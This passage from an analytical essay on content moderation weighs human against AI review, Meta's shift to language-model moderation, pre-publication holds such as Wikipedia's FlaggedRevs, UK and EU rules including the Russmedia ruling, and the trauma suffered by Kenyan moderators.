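In May 2023, during a political crisis, a news outlet posted a video of a politician's speech on Facebook, where people shared it about 20,000 times, according to Vargas Penagos. Taken literally, the politician's words were a call for violence. But he had included himself among the targets, he was speaking in parliament, and a news organisation was reporting his words. A reviewer with a rule about incitement and little time could reasonably decide either way.

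If Meta had used one reviewer, the result would have depended on who happened to open the post. The policy experts corrected the software because they knew the political situation and had time to apply that knowledge. An earlier quick look by a person had provided neither the knowledge nor the time. Few posts can get this much attention, and being newsworthy helped this one.

### Respect, reasons and responsibility

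The argument from dignity holds that an automated decision about something important treats a person as an object, reducing them to what some European legal scholars call a "data shadow", an incomplete picture assembled from records. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the argument. In the strong form, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. The weak form requires the human to do something useful for the person being judged, such as considering their circumstances or letting them object.

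A contractor's one-minute look at a post doesn't satisfy the strong form very well. The contractor doesn't know the creator, applies rules that someone else wrote, and usually has little freedom to depart from them. The creator may never learn that anyone looked. Griffin and Stallman reject the idea that a quick glance by a badly paid and badly treated worker on the other side of the world serves the dignity of the person who demanded it. Even if being considered by someone matters when the creator never learns of it, considering someone takes more than opening their post. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky goes further and calls the strong view anachronistic.

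The weak form requires more than a minute per review but makes more sense. A reviewer who reads the creator's explanation and has the power to act on it gives the creator a voice. Griffin and Stallman think people who are about to lose an account should generally be able to talk to a human representative, except in cases such as spam. Losing an account can mean losing income and friends, while hiding a comment usually does very little harm. Taking dignity seriously would therefore mean doing fewer but longer reviews.

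Another reason for human judgement is that judges should be subject to the rules they apply. The online legal journal Jotwell discussed this idea in a review of *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. In a democracy, anyone who dispenses justice can also be subject to it. A moderator with a Facebook account meets this condition, unlike a language model. But citizens can change their legal system by voting, while neither moderators nor creators can vote on Meta's rules. The argument is therefore weaker for a platform than for a court, though a moderator may still be able to imagine having their own post removed.

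Human review could also give creators better reasons for a decision, which would help them decide whether to accept it or how to contest it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although where the data came from mattered far more. But the reviewer's reasoning seldom reaches a creator who receives only a standard notice naming a rule. Language models can produce a tailored explanation for every removal, but the explanation may not match how the model reached its decision. People also invent reasons after the fact, and scholars disagree about how often. The advantage of a human reviewer is that the creator, or the reviewer's manager, can ask a further question and get an answer from the person who made the decision, though few platforms can afford that for every post.

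A reviewer can fairly bear responsibility for a decision only with enough power, information and time to make it. Without these, Crootof and colleagues warn, the person becomes what other scholars have called a "liability sponge", blamed for a system that someone else designed. They describe the American destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had let crew members transfer control of the steering without realising it, and displayed which station had control in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later bought a modified version of the same system. A moderator who has seconds to approve a flag is in a similar position, with much less authority than a ship's captain. If the removal is wrong, blaming the moderator protects the people who chose the threshold and the quota.

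### Emergencies and delay

Software can fail on a large scale. Late in 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled wrongful removals for a short time. People who review individual posts may be the first to notice such a failure, because their queues fill with absurd flags, but they can help only if someone with the authority to stop the filter listens to them. People also lose skill when software takes over their work, so a company that keeps only a few reviewers for emergencies may find them out of practice when it needs them.

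Human review is also useful because it slows the process. Software can close thousands of accounts before anyone notices a mistake in a rule, but a person who has to approve the first few dozen can stop the rest. The same delay leaves a real threat or a livestreamed attack online for longer, so slowing down makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo and do little harm if they wait, such as closing a political organisation's account a day before an election. A video of child abuse should be removed without waiting for a second opinion.

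### People and language models on the same dilemmas

Language models have recently weakened one defence of human review, that people understand words while software only matches them. Researchers have begun giving the models and people the same difficult cases.

The sociologist Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which of the two was more likely to break a hate speech policy based on X's. Each person judged 15 pairs, for 27,810 decisions in all. The posts varied in the slur they contained, the topic, the author's race and gender, the replies and the number of likes. Six language models received the same pairs. All six were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so Davidson could compare the length of those steps, as a measure of effort, with how long people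 took.

People took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, because they could no longer simply pick the more offensive word. The models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer. Reasoning summaries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also mentioned the replies and likes more often in these cases. When Davidson grouped the pairs by the kinds of language they contained, the correlation between human time and model effort was 0.85 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For single decisions it was only 0.15 to 0.19, partly because many other things, such as distractions, affect how long a person takes to answer a question.

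Davidson suggests that platforms could use the length of a model's reasoning to pick out cases for human review. This would help with posts the model finds difficult, but a model can also be wrong about a post it finds easy, as when it quickly removes a joke in a dialect it barely knows. The low correlation for single decisions is another reason for caution, because a platform has to route posts one at a time. The experiment also couldn't show who was right, because it gave people and models dilemmas with no correct answer. Similar effort does not guarantee similar decisions, though an earlier study by Davidson did find similarities in how people and non-reasoning models used the features of a post to decide.

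### Meta replaces reviewers

The largest test of these questions is under way at Meta. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside contractors and let AI take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic material. It planned to switch in each area only once the new systems consistently outperformed its existing methods. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages.

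Language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a June *Financial Times* report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wanted them to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. Insiders suggested that the savings, worth billions of dollars, would help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied that cost was the motive and cited quality.

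Meta reports that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. Suppose that reviewers act on 1,000 posts and are wrong about 90 of them, close to the error rate in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), in which about 91% of actions on Facebook were correct. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the models, reviewing the same content, would act on about 1,079 posts and be wrong about 78. They would catch 91 more violations and wrongly remove 12 fewer posts. This moderate gain per thousand posts becomes large across Facebook and Instagram, and the models cost far less than human reviewers.

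The gain is much greater in some areas. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, Meta's systems caught twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If Meta measured both results the same way, the gain in other areas must be below the 13% average, and the models may do worse than people in some of them.

An overall average could hide similar differences between languages. Suppose that reviewers are wrong 10% of the time in every language, and that 90% of decisions concern posts in major languages. If the models are wrong 8% of the time in those languages and 15% in the rest, they make 13% fewer mistakes than reviewers overall but 50% more in the smaller languages. These numbers are invented, but they show how Meta's figure and complaints about smaller languages could both be accurate. A model may also support a language but perform poorly in it. Tonneau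 and colleagues found that filters for hateful tweets were much worse in Arabic than in English.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people apply Meta's policies to label a sample of the posts it has acted on. Sometimes two people check a post and a third breaks any tie. A model that "makes fewer mistakes" is therefore one that agrees more often with these labellers about Meta's rules, whether or not the rules are fair. The labels are not entirely stable either. In late 2025, the share of Instagram views that were of nudity seemed to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta put down to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

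Meta's statement doesn't identify the reviewers it used for comparison, and contractors working under a quota are easier to outperform than specialists. It doesn't identify the model either. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* noted that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta quoted the same two percentages in June and again in November, when it attributed them to its "latest tests".

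### The employees' account

Meta employees gave a different picture in a *Guardian* report of November 25, 2026. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their claims that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it should leave alone. Creators have more trouble getting such mistakes fixed, even if they know someone at the company. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the *Guardian*'s description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

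Some Meta employees also thought opaque AI systems could hide contentious decisions, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The count depends on which cases reach the group and doesn't show whether software or a person closed the accounts. Meta called claims of political bias baseless and said users can appeal.

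The employees have reasons to think badly of a system that replaced their colleagues, and Meta has reasons to praise it. The cases the employees have come across can't establish how common mistakes are, and Meta's averages don't show whether mistakes are concentrated in particular languages or political movements. Error rates for each language and policy area, measured on posts labelled by independent native speakers, would do much to settle the disagreement.

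The mistakes also do more harm in some places than in others. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warned that past moderation failures at Meta had allowed online abuse in the region to turn quickly into persecution offline. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026, including some in the teams that deal with such abuse. A model that does better on average could still leave users in such places worse off if the experts who knew their region are gone.

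### If the machine is better

If Meta's models do turn out to be better than reviewers in every language, human involvement could make the results worse. Computer scientists have discussed this stage as a "point of no return". In May 2025, Vargas Penagos wrote that automated moderation had not reached it, but the results on sexual solicitation suggest that it may have done so since for some kinds of post. On those posts, a reviewer with the power to overrule the software would often replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Letting the software decide would also spare people from looking at disturbing material.

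A reviewer who is wrong more often than the software can still help catch its mistakes, as long as the two make different ones. If the software is wrong 8% of the time and the reviewer 10%, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 16% of posts, which will include nine-tenths of the software's mistakes. The software will be right slightly more often than the reviewer on these posts, so the platform shouldn't simply follow the reviewer, but it could send them to a specialist. The real benefit would be smaller because the errors are usually related, especially if the software was trained on the same reviewers' past decisions.

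Griffin and Stallman would replace human review of every contested decision with a smaller, better-paid group of experts who review representative samples, find out why the software makes mistakes, and correct it. They point out that YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in three months. If creators contested 1% of those removals and each case took one minute, the work would occupy about 370 full-time reviewers. YouTube could afford that, but at ten minutes per case, which is closer to what the dignity argument requires, it would need about 3,700 reviewers for comments alone.

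Sampling improves the system for future creators but does nothing for someone whose post was wrongly removed and is not in the sample. To help them, the company would have to search for cases similar to the mistakes found in the sample and restore those posts too. Software could do this, and it would be fairer than waiting for each creator to complain.

Meta still needs people to read posts, even if they decide fewer cases. Its models have learned partly from reviewers' decisions on appeals. Slang, political slogans and ways of avoiding filters keep changing, and software performs worse on posts unlike those it learned from. Meta could miss a drop in quality in a language that few of its remaining reviewers speak, because labellers need to understand new expressions to notice that the model has misclassified posts containing them.

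## Should people be shielded from material nobody has checked?

As Meta and other companies hand reviews to AI, more posts reach their audience without a person having looked at them. Most of the dispute about unvetted material concerns these posts and those that software has flagged as suspicious but no person has reviewed yet.

Most unchecked posts are harmless. On the imaginary platform described earlier, 997,000 of the million daily posts break no rule. Anyone who wants to keep posts from the public until they are checked needs a reason strong enough to justify delaying those as well.

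### Whom a check protects

Some checks protect the viewer and others protect someone else. The two kinds need different justifications, because an adult can accept a risk to themselves but not on another person's behalf.

In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an ad on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace site, claiming that a woman offered sexual services and showing her photographs and phone number without her consent. Russmedia Digital, the site's owner, removed the ad within an hour of her request, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data protection* (2025). By then it had appeared on other websites, where it stayed online. Viewers' willingness to see the ad could not have made it acceptable, and removing it quickly did not undo the harm. The case for checking material before publication is strongest when an item exposes someone who never agreed to appear and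 copies can outlast the original.

Harm to the viewer can also be permanent. Someone who watches a filmed killing can't unsee it, and removing the video an hour later helps only people who haven't opened it yet. But some adults, such as a reporter covering a war or a person looking for a missing relative, have good reasons to watch. Stopping them for their own good would be paternalism. A warning screen protects most viewers and still leaves the decision to them.

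Software puts such videos in the feeds of many people who never chose to see them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Offense to Others* (1985), proposed judging offensive material partly by how easily unwilling people can avoid it, and gave little weight to complaints from those who had sought it out. By that test, a violent video that plays automatically in a feed is much harder to defend than the same video behind a warning. The strength of the objection therefore depends partly on the company, which decides how much choice users have.

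Children are less able to judge what a video may do to them. In a survey reported in Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026), 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing or hearing harmful content online within four weeks. The figure, from late 2025, was about the same as in spring 2025, before the UK's child safety duties took effect. When Ofcom asked about one particular occasion, the most common answer, given by 35%, was that they had been scrolling through their feed. These figures depend on children's memories and include bullying, some of which may happen in private messages that rules about feeds would not cover.

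Shielding can also lead to more speech. Tran, Champion and colleagues, whose study of Wikipedia appears below, cite earlier research in which people were more willing to take part in a moderated community than in an unmoderated one. Someone who expects abuse may stay silent, and nobody counts the posts they would have written.

### The case against waiting for approval

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion harms the people who would have heard it. They lose the truth if the opinion is true, and if it is false they lose the chance to test their own view against it, so their belief becomes a habit they can't defend. He also argued that whoever suppresses an opinion assumes they can't be mistaken about it, which a company can't justify assuming when it knows its filter makes errors.

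In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that a state may not restrict expression on the ground that it could lead its audience to false beliefs or convince them that a harmful act is worth doing. He argued that to govern their own lives, adults have to decide for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on. Scanlon later found his 1972 principle too strong as stated.

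Scanlon's principle does not cover everything people might publish. He thought a state could stop an inventor from handing out a simple recipe for nerve gas, because the recipe gives people a means of doing harm and no reasons to weigh. Publishing a woman's photographs without her consent harms her regardless of what viewers come to believe. Mill's and Scanlon's arguments are strongest against withholding political claims or disputed health advice on the grounds that adults might find them persuasive.

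Mill also thought the circumstances of speech mattered. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could punish someone who said so to an angry crowd outside a dealer's house. Recommending a false rumour to thousands of people near a riot is closer to addressing that crowd than to printing a newspaper. In *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025), Ofcom pointed to the riots that followed the Southport murders in England in 2024 as a time when fast-spreading illegal posts could do severe harm.

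In *Areopagitica* (1644), John Milton objected to the tedium of the licensers' work, which Vargas Penagos describes, and to making authors ask permission at all, but he accepted that authorities could punish a harmful book after it came out. The English jurist William Blackstone later turned this distinction into a legal definition of liberty of the press as the absence of restraint before publication. Lawyers call such restraint "prior restraint".

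A wrongful decision silences the creator whether it comes before or after publication, but the timing still matters. When a platform removes a published post, some people have seen it and can argue that the platform was wrong, whereas the public can't judge a post that was held before publication. A removal also requires somebody to find fault with the post, while a hold silences the creator by default until somebody clears it. Reviewers may be blamed for approving a bad post, but hardly anyone will notice if they hold a good one for another day.

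A biased filter would make this default unfair as well as slow. Vargas Penagos recounts a warning from the UN's expert on freedom of expression that automated systems tend to act against harmless posts when the company loses little by over-moderating. The expert's example was a scientist's program that rated restaurant reviews by their mood. It gave reviews low scores for containing the word "Mexican", because the online text it had learned from associated the word with illegality. If a platform held posts on the basis of such scores, some groups would wait longer than others for their posts to appear.

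Some posts also lose their value if they are held for review. A notice about tonight's protest is useless tomorrow, and so is a reply to an argument that has moved on. A livestream can't be reviewed before it is broadcast, which is why Ofcom proposed in 2025 that services with livestreaming should have human moderators available at all times.

Mill and Scanlon were writing about states, so their arguments apply less directly to a company that declines to recommend a video than to a regulator that tells the company what to hold back. Viewers can look for the video elsewhere, although a few companies control most of the places where they would look. The arguments are also stronger against keeping an item off the service than against leaving it out of a feed, because an adult can still search for an item that is online.

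The case for shielding is stronger for children. Mill limited his principle to adults, so it does not justify a company showing a 12-year-old violent material nobody has checked. Teenagers still have an interest in information their parents might not choose for them, about health or sexuality for example, and that interest grows as they approach 18. The objections based on timing apply whatever the audience's age, because they concern the speaker's interests as well as the audience's. Keeping a post only from children harms the speaker much less than holding it back from everyone.

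Protecting people who appear without their consent is a good reason to keep unchecked material from viewers of any age, because the viewer's maturity makes no difference to the person in the picture.

### Ways to handle an unchecked post

Companies have several ways to act on these reasons, and each puts its costs on different people.

| Design | Cost to viewers | Cost to new creators |
|---|---|---|
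| Publish, then check | Some see violations before anyone acts | Small, unless a filter or viewer flags the post |
| Publish, but don't recommend until checked | Followers and searchers can still see violations, and feeds are less current | Large, because they have few followers |
| Hold everything until checked | Few violations, but slow conversation and no live material | A wait for every post |
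| Show only approved items | Much good material is missing | No audience until someone approves them |
| Let users set filters | Work, and mistakes in the settings | Reach varies for reasons they can't see |

A large platform cannot feasibly hold every post until a person has checked it. At one minute per post, the imaginary platform would need about 2,080 people working eight-hour shifts, compared with 47 to check only the posts its filter flags. At the same rate, TikTok would need more than 200,000 people to check its 100 million videos a day.

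Holding only flagged posts is affordable, but it still harms innocent creators. Only about 12% of the imaginary filter's flags are correct, so the platform would delay about seven harmless posts for each violation it held. Violations that the filter missed would still be published. Let h be the harm a violation does if it stays visible while it waits for review, and d the loss from delaying a harmless post for the same time. Holding a post is worthwhile only if p × h is greater than (1 − p) × d, where p is again the probability that the post breaks a rule. For the average flagged post, h has to be more than about seven times d.

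A suspected image of child abuse easily passes that test, but a suspected insult usually doesn't. Both h and d depend on how long the review takes, so a company with enough reviewers to answer within minutes has a much easier choice than one that takes days.

Keeping a post out of recommendations until it has been checked means that fewer strangers see a violation, while a harmless post still reaches the creator's followers. The delay may hardly matter to a creator with 50,000 followers. But a new creator has almost no audience outside recommendations, so for them this is close to withholding the post entirely.

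An approved-only mode shows a child nothing until a parent approves it. On YouTube Kids, Google's video app for children, parents can restrict a child to videos and channels they have picked, with search turned off. This suits a small child whose parents have time to choose, but becomes too restrictive for an older one. A parent who approves a whole channel also accepts future videos that nobody in the family has seen. In Ofcom's survey, exposure to harmful content was much lower on YouTube Kids than on YouTube itself. That comparison doesn't isolate the mode's effect, because it includes YouTube Kids users who aren't in approved-only mode, and the app's users are likely to be younger than YouTube's.

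User-set filters fit the argument from autonomy best, because each adult decides what to risk seeing. The UK's Online Safety Act requires the largest services to offer some tools of this kind, and Ofcom began consulting on how they should do so in July 2026, according to the law firm Wiggin (2026). But these filters protect only the people who use them, so they don't help a woman whose photographs other people can still see.

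Holding material for review can also let in people whom a platform would otherwise exclude. Wikipedia blocks people from editing through Tor, a network that hides a user's identity, although earlier research found that Tor users' contributions could be valuable. If a reviewer checked these edits before publication, Wikipedia could accept them without much risk to its readers.

### What happened when Wikipedia held edits back

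The best evidence on holding items back comes from Wikipedia, because several of its language editions switched from publishing every edit immediately to holding some of them, and its records are public. The German edition switched first, in 2008 (Tran, 2024, *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation*). Its software, FlaggedRevs, divides editors into trusted and untrusted. People without accounts are always untrusted. On German Wikipedia, editors with accounts become trusted after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments.

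Edits by trusted editors appear immediately. Other edits go into a queue, and readers continue to see the last approved version of the article. A volunteer with review rights then approves each edit, undoes it, or improves it and publishes the result.

*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compares the 12 months before and after 17 language editions adopted the system. It uses an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a change and estimates how far the later months depart from it. Each outcome is measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an edition's monthly figures normally vary, so that the huge German edition doesn't dominate the results. In the table, a "bad" edit is one that another editor undid.

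| Immediate change, in standard deviations | Editors without accounts | First-time editors with accounts | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edits visible to readers | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| All bad edits | −0.54 | +0.02 | −0.40 |
| All edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

Readers saw far fewer bad edits, partly because an edit in the queue is invisible until someone approves it. But the drop also shows that reviewers were catching bad edits instead of approving everything. Edits by returning editors, most of whom the system didn't affect, showed no clear change.

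The legal scholar James Grimmelmann argued that reviewing contributions before publication teaches people to check their own work. Tran and colleagues found little evidence of this. People without accounts made fewer bad edits, but the drop was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The share of edits that other editors undid hardly changed in any group.

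People without accounts made fewer contributions. Tran and colleagues write that this drop also fails the stricter test, but their reported p-value of 0.003 is below the test's limit of 0.00625. The evidence that holding edits back discourages casual contributors may therefore be stronger than their summary suggests. First-time editors with accounts were no less active, and the changes for all editors together were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

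To find out whether newcomers came back, the researchers examined nearly two million new editors who started within 90 days of an edition's switch to FlaggedRevs. Before the switch, about 67% of registered newcomers whose first edit never appeared made another edit within 60 days. FlaggedRevs reduced this by only about 2%. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more in the number and quality of edits, so it could have missed moderate effects. It also had no comparison group of editions that never adopted the system, but the editions switched at different times, which makes a shared outside cause less likely.

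Waiting times differed widely among the editions. German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days for such edits. An average over 17 editions is weak evidence of how a 13-day wait affects a contributor. FlaggedRevs also didn't notify editors when a reviewer approved or rejected their work, so some may never have known that their edits were awaiting review.

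Holding material for review would probably do more harm on a commercial platform than on Wikipedia. When Wikipedia holds an edit, readers can still see the earlier version of the article, but when a video service holds a video, viewers have nothing in its place. A creator may also earn most of a video's income in its first days, while Wikipedia's editors earn nothing from their edits. Wikipedia's reviewers are volunteers who care about the articles, and they don't have to check edits by people they already trust. If a commercial platform copied that exemption, only newcomers would face the delay, and an established creator who broke a rule would still publish immediately.

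The system achieved its aims, but Tran writes that enthusiasm for it waned over time, as editors kept worrying about its effect on their communities' growth despite repeated trials and adjustments. In April 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stopped new deployments because of technical problems and the staff time they took. The Foundation's experience suggests that the work of running a hold can be a bigger obstacle than the loss of contributors.

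### Children's feeds in the UK

The UK plans a milder form of holding material back from children. British law already separates two kinds of legal but harmful material (Ofcom, 2026). Services must keep under-18s from seeing any pornography or material about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They may carry other harmful content, such as violent material and dangerous challenges, but must not push it to children in their feeds.

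In June 2025 Ofcom proposed a further rule that platforms should not recommend content showing signs of being illegal to any user until someone or something had reviewed it. The final version is narrower. *Online Safety* (Ofcom, 2026) recommends that certain providers take action to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the minister's statement to Parliament, describes the aim as protecting children from suspected illegal content in those feeds "while it is assessed". Neither description specifies whether a person must do the assessing.

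The measure isn't in force. The government laid it before Parliament on November 16, 2026, as part of a package. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) sets out the package, which amends four codes and adds a fifth. Parliament has 40 days to object, and less than half that time had passed by December 5. If neither House objects, Ofcom may issue the codes, and the new measures take effect 21 days later. Even then, a company may protect children in another way if it records how its approach meets its legal duties.

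Limiting the rule to children answers much of the argument from Mill, because adults keep their access and creators keep their adult audience. A suspicious post also stays online while it waits to be checked. The rule still disadvantages older teenagers and the creators they follow. If a filter mistook the museum guide's rifle clip for an illegal weapons advertisement, a 17-year-old history student might not come across it until the check was over. A similar delay to a post about a current event could mean the student never comes across it.

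The measure can work only if a service knows which of its users are children, because a child whom the software takes for an adult gets the adult feed. Ofcom found that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 had used at least one of five large services in a month, although those services set a minimum age of 13. Some of these children may have used supervised YouTube accounts, which the rules allow. The government plans to ban under-16s from social media. In *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*, Griffiths (2026) reminded companies on Ofcom's behalf that their existing duties continue in the meantime. If the ban takes effect and works, the measure will mainly concern 16- and 17-year-olds on the services the ban covers.

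Ofcom pressed TikTok and YouTube to make their feeds safer. Both replied that their feeds were already safe and made no significant new commitments. Ofcom has demanded details of how they detect harmful content, and it may take enforcement action.

### The Russmedia ruling

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, went further than Ofcom, for a different reason. After the woman in the Romanian advertisement sued, a court ordered Russmedia to pay her €7,000. A higher court reversed the decision because it considered the company only a host of other people's material. She appealed, and the next court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law.

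On December 2, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the operator of an online marketplace is a "controller" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and so shares responsibility for personal data in users' ads. Before publishing, the operator must identify ads that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life or health, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse the ad unless the person described has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. It must also try to prevent other sites from copying ads that contain sensitive data. The EU's rules protecting hosts from liability don't excuse it from these duties.

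Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, treats the Russmedia judgment as a case about using someone's image without consent. Seen that way, it rests on the strongest reason for shielding people. Critics object that the required checks might reach too far, because a site can't tell which ads contain sensitive data without examining all of them. heise's *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ* concluded that, in practice, operators would probably have to check every new publication. Verfassungsblog's *A General Obligation to Monitor* (2025) complained that the court had upended the principle of European platform law since 2000, under which a host acts once someone notifies it of illegal material.

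Keller (2026), in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, warned that the judgment could encourage platforms to remove far more lawful expression. The identity check might also require someone writing anonymously about their own illness to prove who they are before the post can appear, even though the rule is meant to protect them.

Tuchtfeld (2023), in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, had already criticised the European Court of Human Rights, which did not decide Russmedia, for favouring upload filters. Mast (2026), in *Responsibility in the Platform Quadrangle*, found the reasoning in Russmedia unconvincing. He treats such disputes as a balance among creators, platforms, the people a post affects and its audience. On that view, a rule designed to protect the woman's rights also needs to account for the other users whose posts it would delay.

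The judgment may cover much less than its critics fear. It concerned a marketplace for advertisements, and Keller's *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* (2026) sets out grounds on which other platforms could argue that the duties don't apply to them. The court also asked for "appropriate" measures, which under the GDPR depend on the risk and the circumstances of the processing. A small site selling furniture need not take the same measures as a site for escort ads. Software can do much of the screening, leaving human review and identity checks for the few ads that need them.

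The court held the operator responsible mainly because an ad becomes accessible to internet users only through the marketplace. The same is true of a post on a social network, which makes the narrow reading harder to defend. The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had reached a different result because he saw the marketplace as a mere "processor", which handles the data in the ads on someone else's behalf, according to LexBlog. The Hamburg data protection authority says in *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026) that the judgment's principles can extend to social networks that count as controllers. Within weeks of the judgment, Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) noted that different parties were already reading it in very different ways.

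A narrower rule, covering only ads for sexual services, could have protected the woman. A marketplace can usually recognise these ads from their category or wording, and could hold each one until the advertiser proves their identity. Other sellers would not be affected. "Sensitive data" is a much broader category, since even an ad for a used wheelchair can reveal that its owner was ill.

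## What is owed to the people who look so that users need not?

Unless software makes the decision alone, somebody has to watch a violent video to keep it from users, so human review moves the exposure from a large audience to a small workforce. On the imaginary platform described earlier, a user who reads 100 random posts a day comes across a violation about once every three days. Each of the 47 reviewers reads about 480 flagged posts in a shift, and about 57 of them break the rules. If the company improved its filter until 74% of its flags were correct, the same shift would contain about 355 violations. Many of these would be spam, but each hour of review would still be worse for the reviewer.

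The total harm is probably smaller when one person watches a video of a killing than when thousands do, but that doesn't settle what the one person is owed. Most people accept that firefighters face danger for others, provided they know the risks, earn a decent wage, have good equipment and get treatment if they are hurt. A company can fairly ask people to review its worst uploads if it meets the same conditions.

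### What the work does to reviewers

According to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025), journalists valued the moderation industry at $8 billion in 2024. But only a few recent studies have measured reviewers' wellbeing, and researchers disagree about what to measure.

In an online survey for *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Ruth Spence and colleagues found that moderators who saw distressing material more often reported more psychological distress. More than a third scored in the moderate to severe range on a standard questionnaire. Spence and Jeffrey DeMarco found similar results among 160 commercial moderators in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025). About 77% of them had seen hate speech and 34% child sexual abuse material, according to MDX, the researchers' university.

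A survey at one point in time can't prove the work caused the distress. Distressed moderators may be more willing to answer, while those who became too ill to work may be missing from the sample. But if the material itself does harm, distress should rise with exposure, as it did here.

The most serious evidence comes from Nairobi, where Facebook opened a review centre in 2019 with Sama, a Californian outsourcing company. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of the 185 former moderators who were suing Meta and Sama. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reported that he classed 81% of those he assessed as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Kanyanya concluded that the work was the main cause. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) reported that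 symptoms had lasted at least a year after people left the job, and that at least 40 of the moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines.

These moderators volunteered for assessment, had money at stake, and were assessed without a comparison group. Some of the possible bias can be bounded. Even if none of the 41 claimants whom Kanyanya did not assess had severe PTSD, the share among all claimants would be 63%. Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the case, says Sama made 260 moderators redundant in Nairobi in 2023. If all the claimants came from that group and only those Kanyanya diagnosed had severe PTSD, the share of the group with the condition would be 45%. Neither calculation allows for overdiagnosis, which only an independent examination could rule out.

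### Consent, pay and care in Nairobi

Muthoni (2026) reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that one claimant, a 32-year-old Kenyan, said his job interview was about his personality and nobody warned him what he would see. On his first day he watched militants make five men dig their own graves and then kill them. He stayed because he did not want to lose the job. Even with a warning, an applicant can hardly know how months of such videos will affect them. Consent therefore has to include a real chance to stop later, but some moderators were migrants who risked having to leave Kenya if they lost their jobs.

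The claimants say they earned about $2.20 an hour, while moderators in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. An employer's argument that wages should follow local living costs is weaker for the part of a wage that compensates for risk, because PTSD does no less damage in a cheaper city. The court papers put medical cover at around 50,000 shillings, or about $390, for each moderator.

Odongo reports that managers initially expected a decision within 70 seconds and later cut this to 50. Confidentiality agreements stopped many moderators from telling their families, or even a therapist, what was making them ill.

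Meta told CNN that its contracts set out expectations about counselling, training and fair pay, and that reviewers could choose to see graphic material blurred or in black and white. Meta, Sama and Majorel, the contractor that took over from Sama, deny the claims and say that professionals at the workplace looked after moderators' mental health.

No court has yet decided whether the moderators' claims against Meta and Sama are valid. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued both companies in May 2022, and a larger group sued in March 2023 after Sama dismissed them. *Kenya*, a timeline by the human rights group BHRRC, which monitors companies, lists the early steps. Meta argued that it was not the moderators' employer and that a Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over a foreign company. The labour court rejected the jurisdiction argument in April 2023, and an appeal court did the same in September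 2024, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Meta turned to the Supreme Court, but a judge refused to suspend the case in the meantime, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*.

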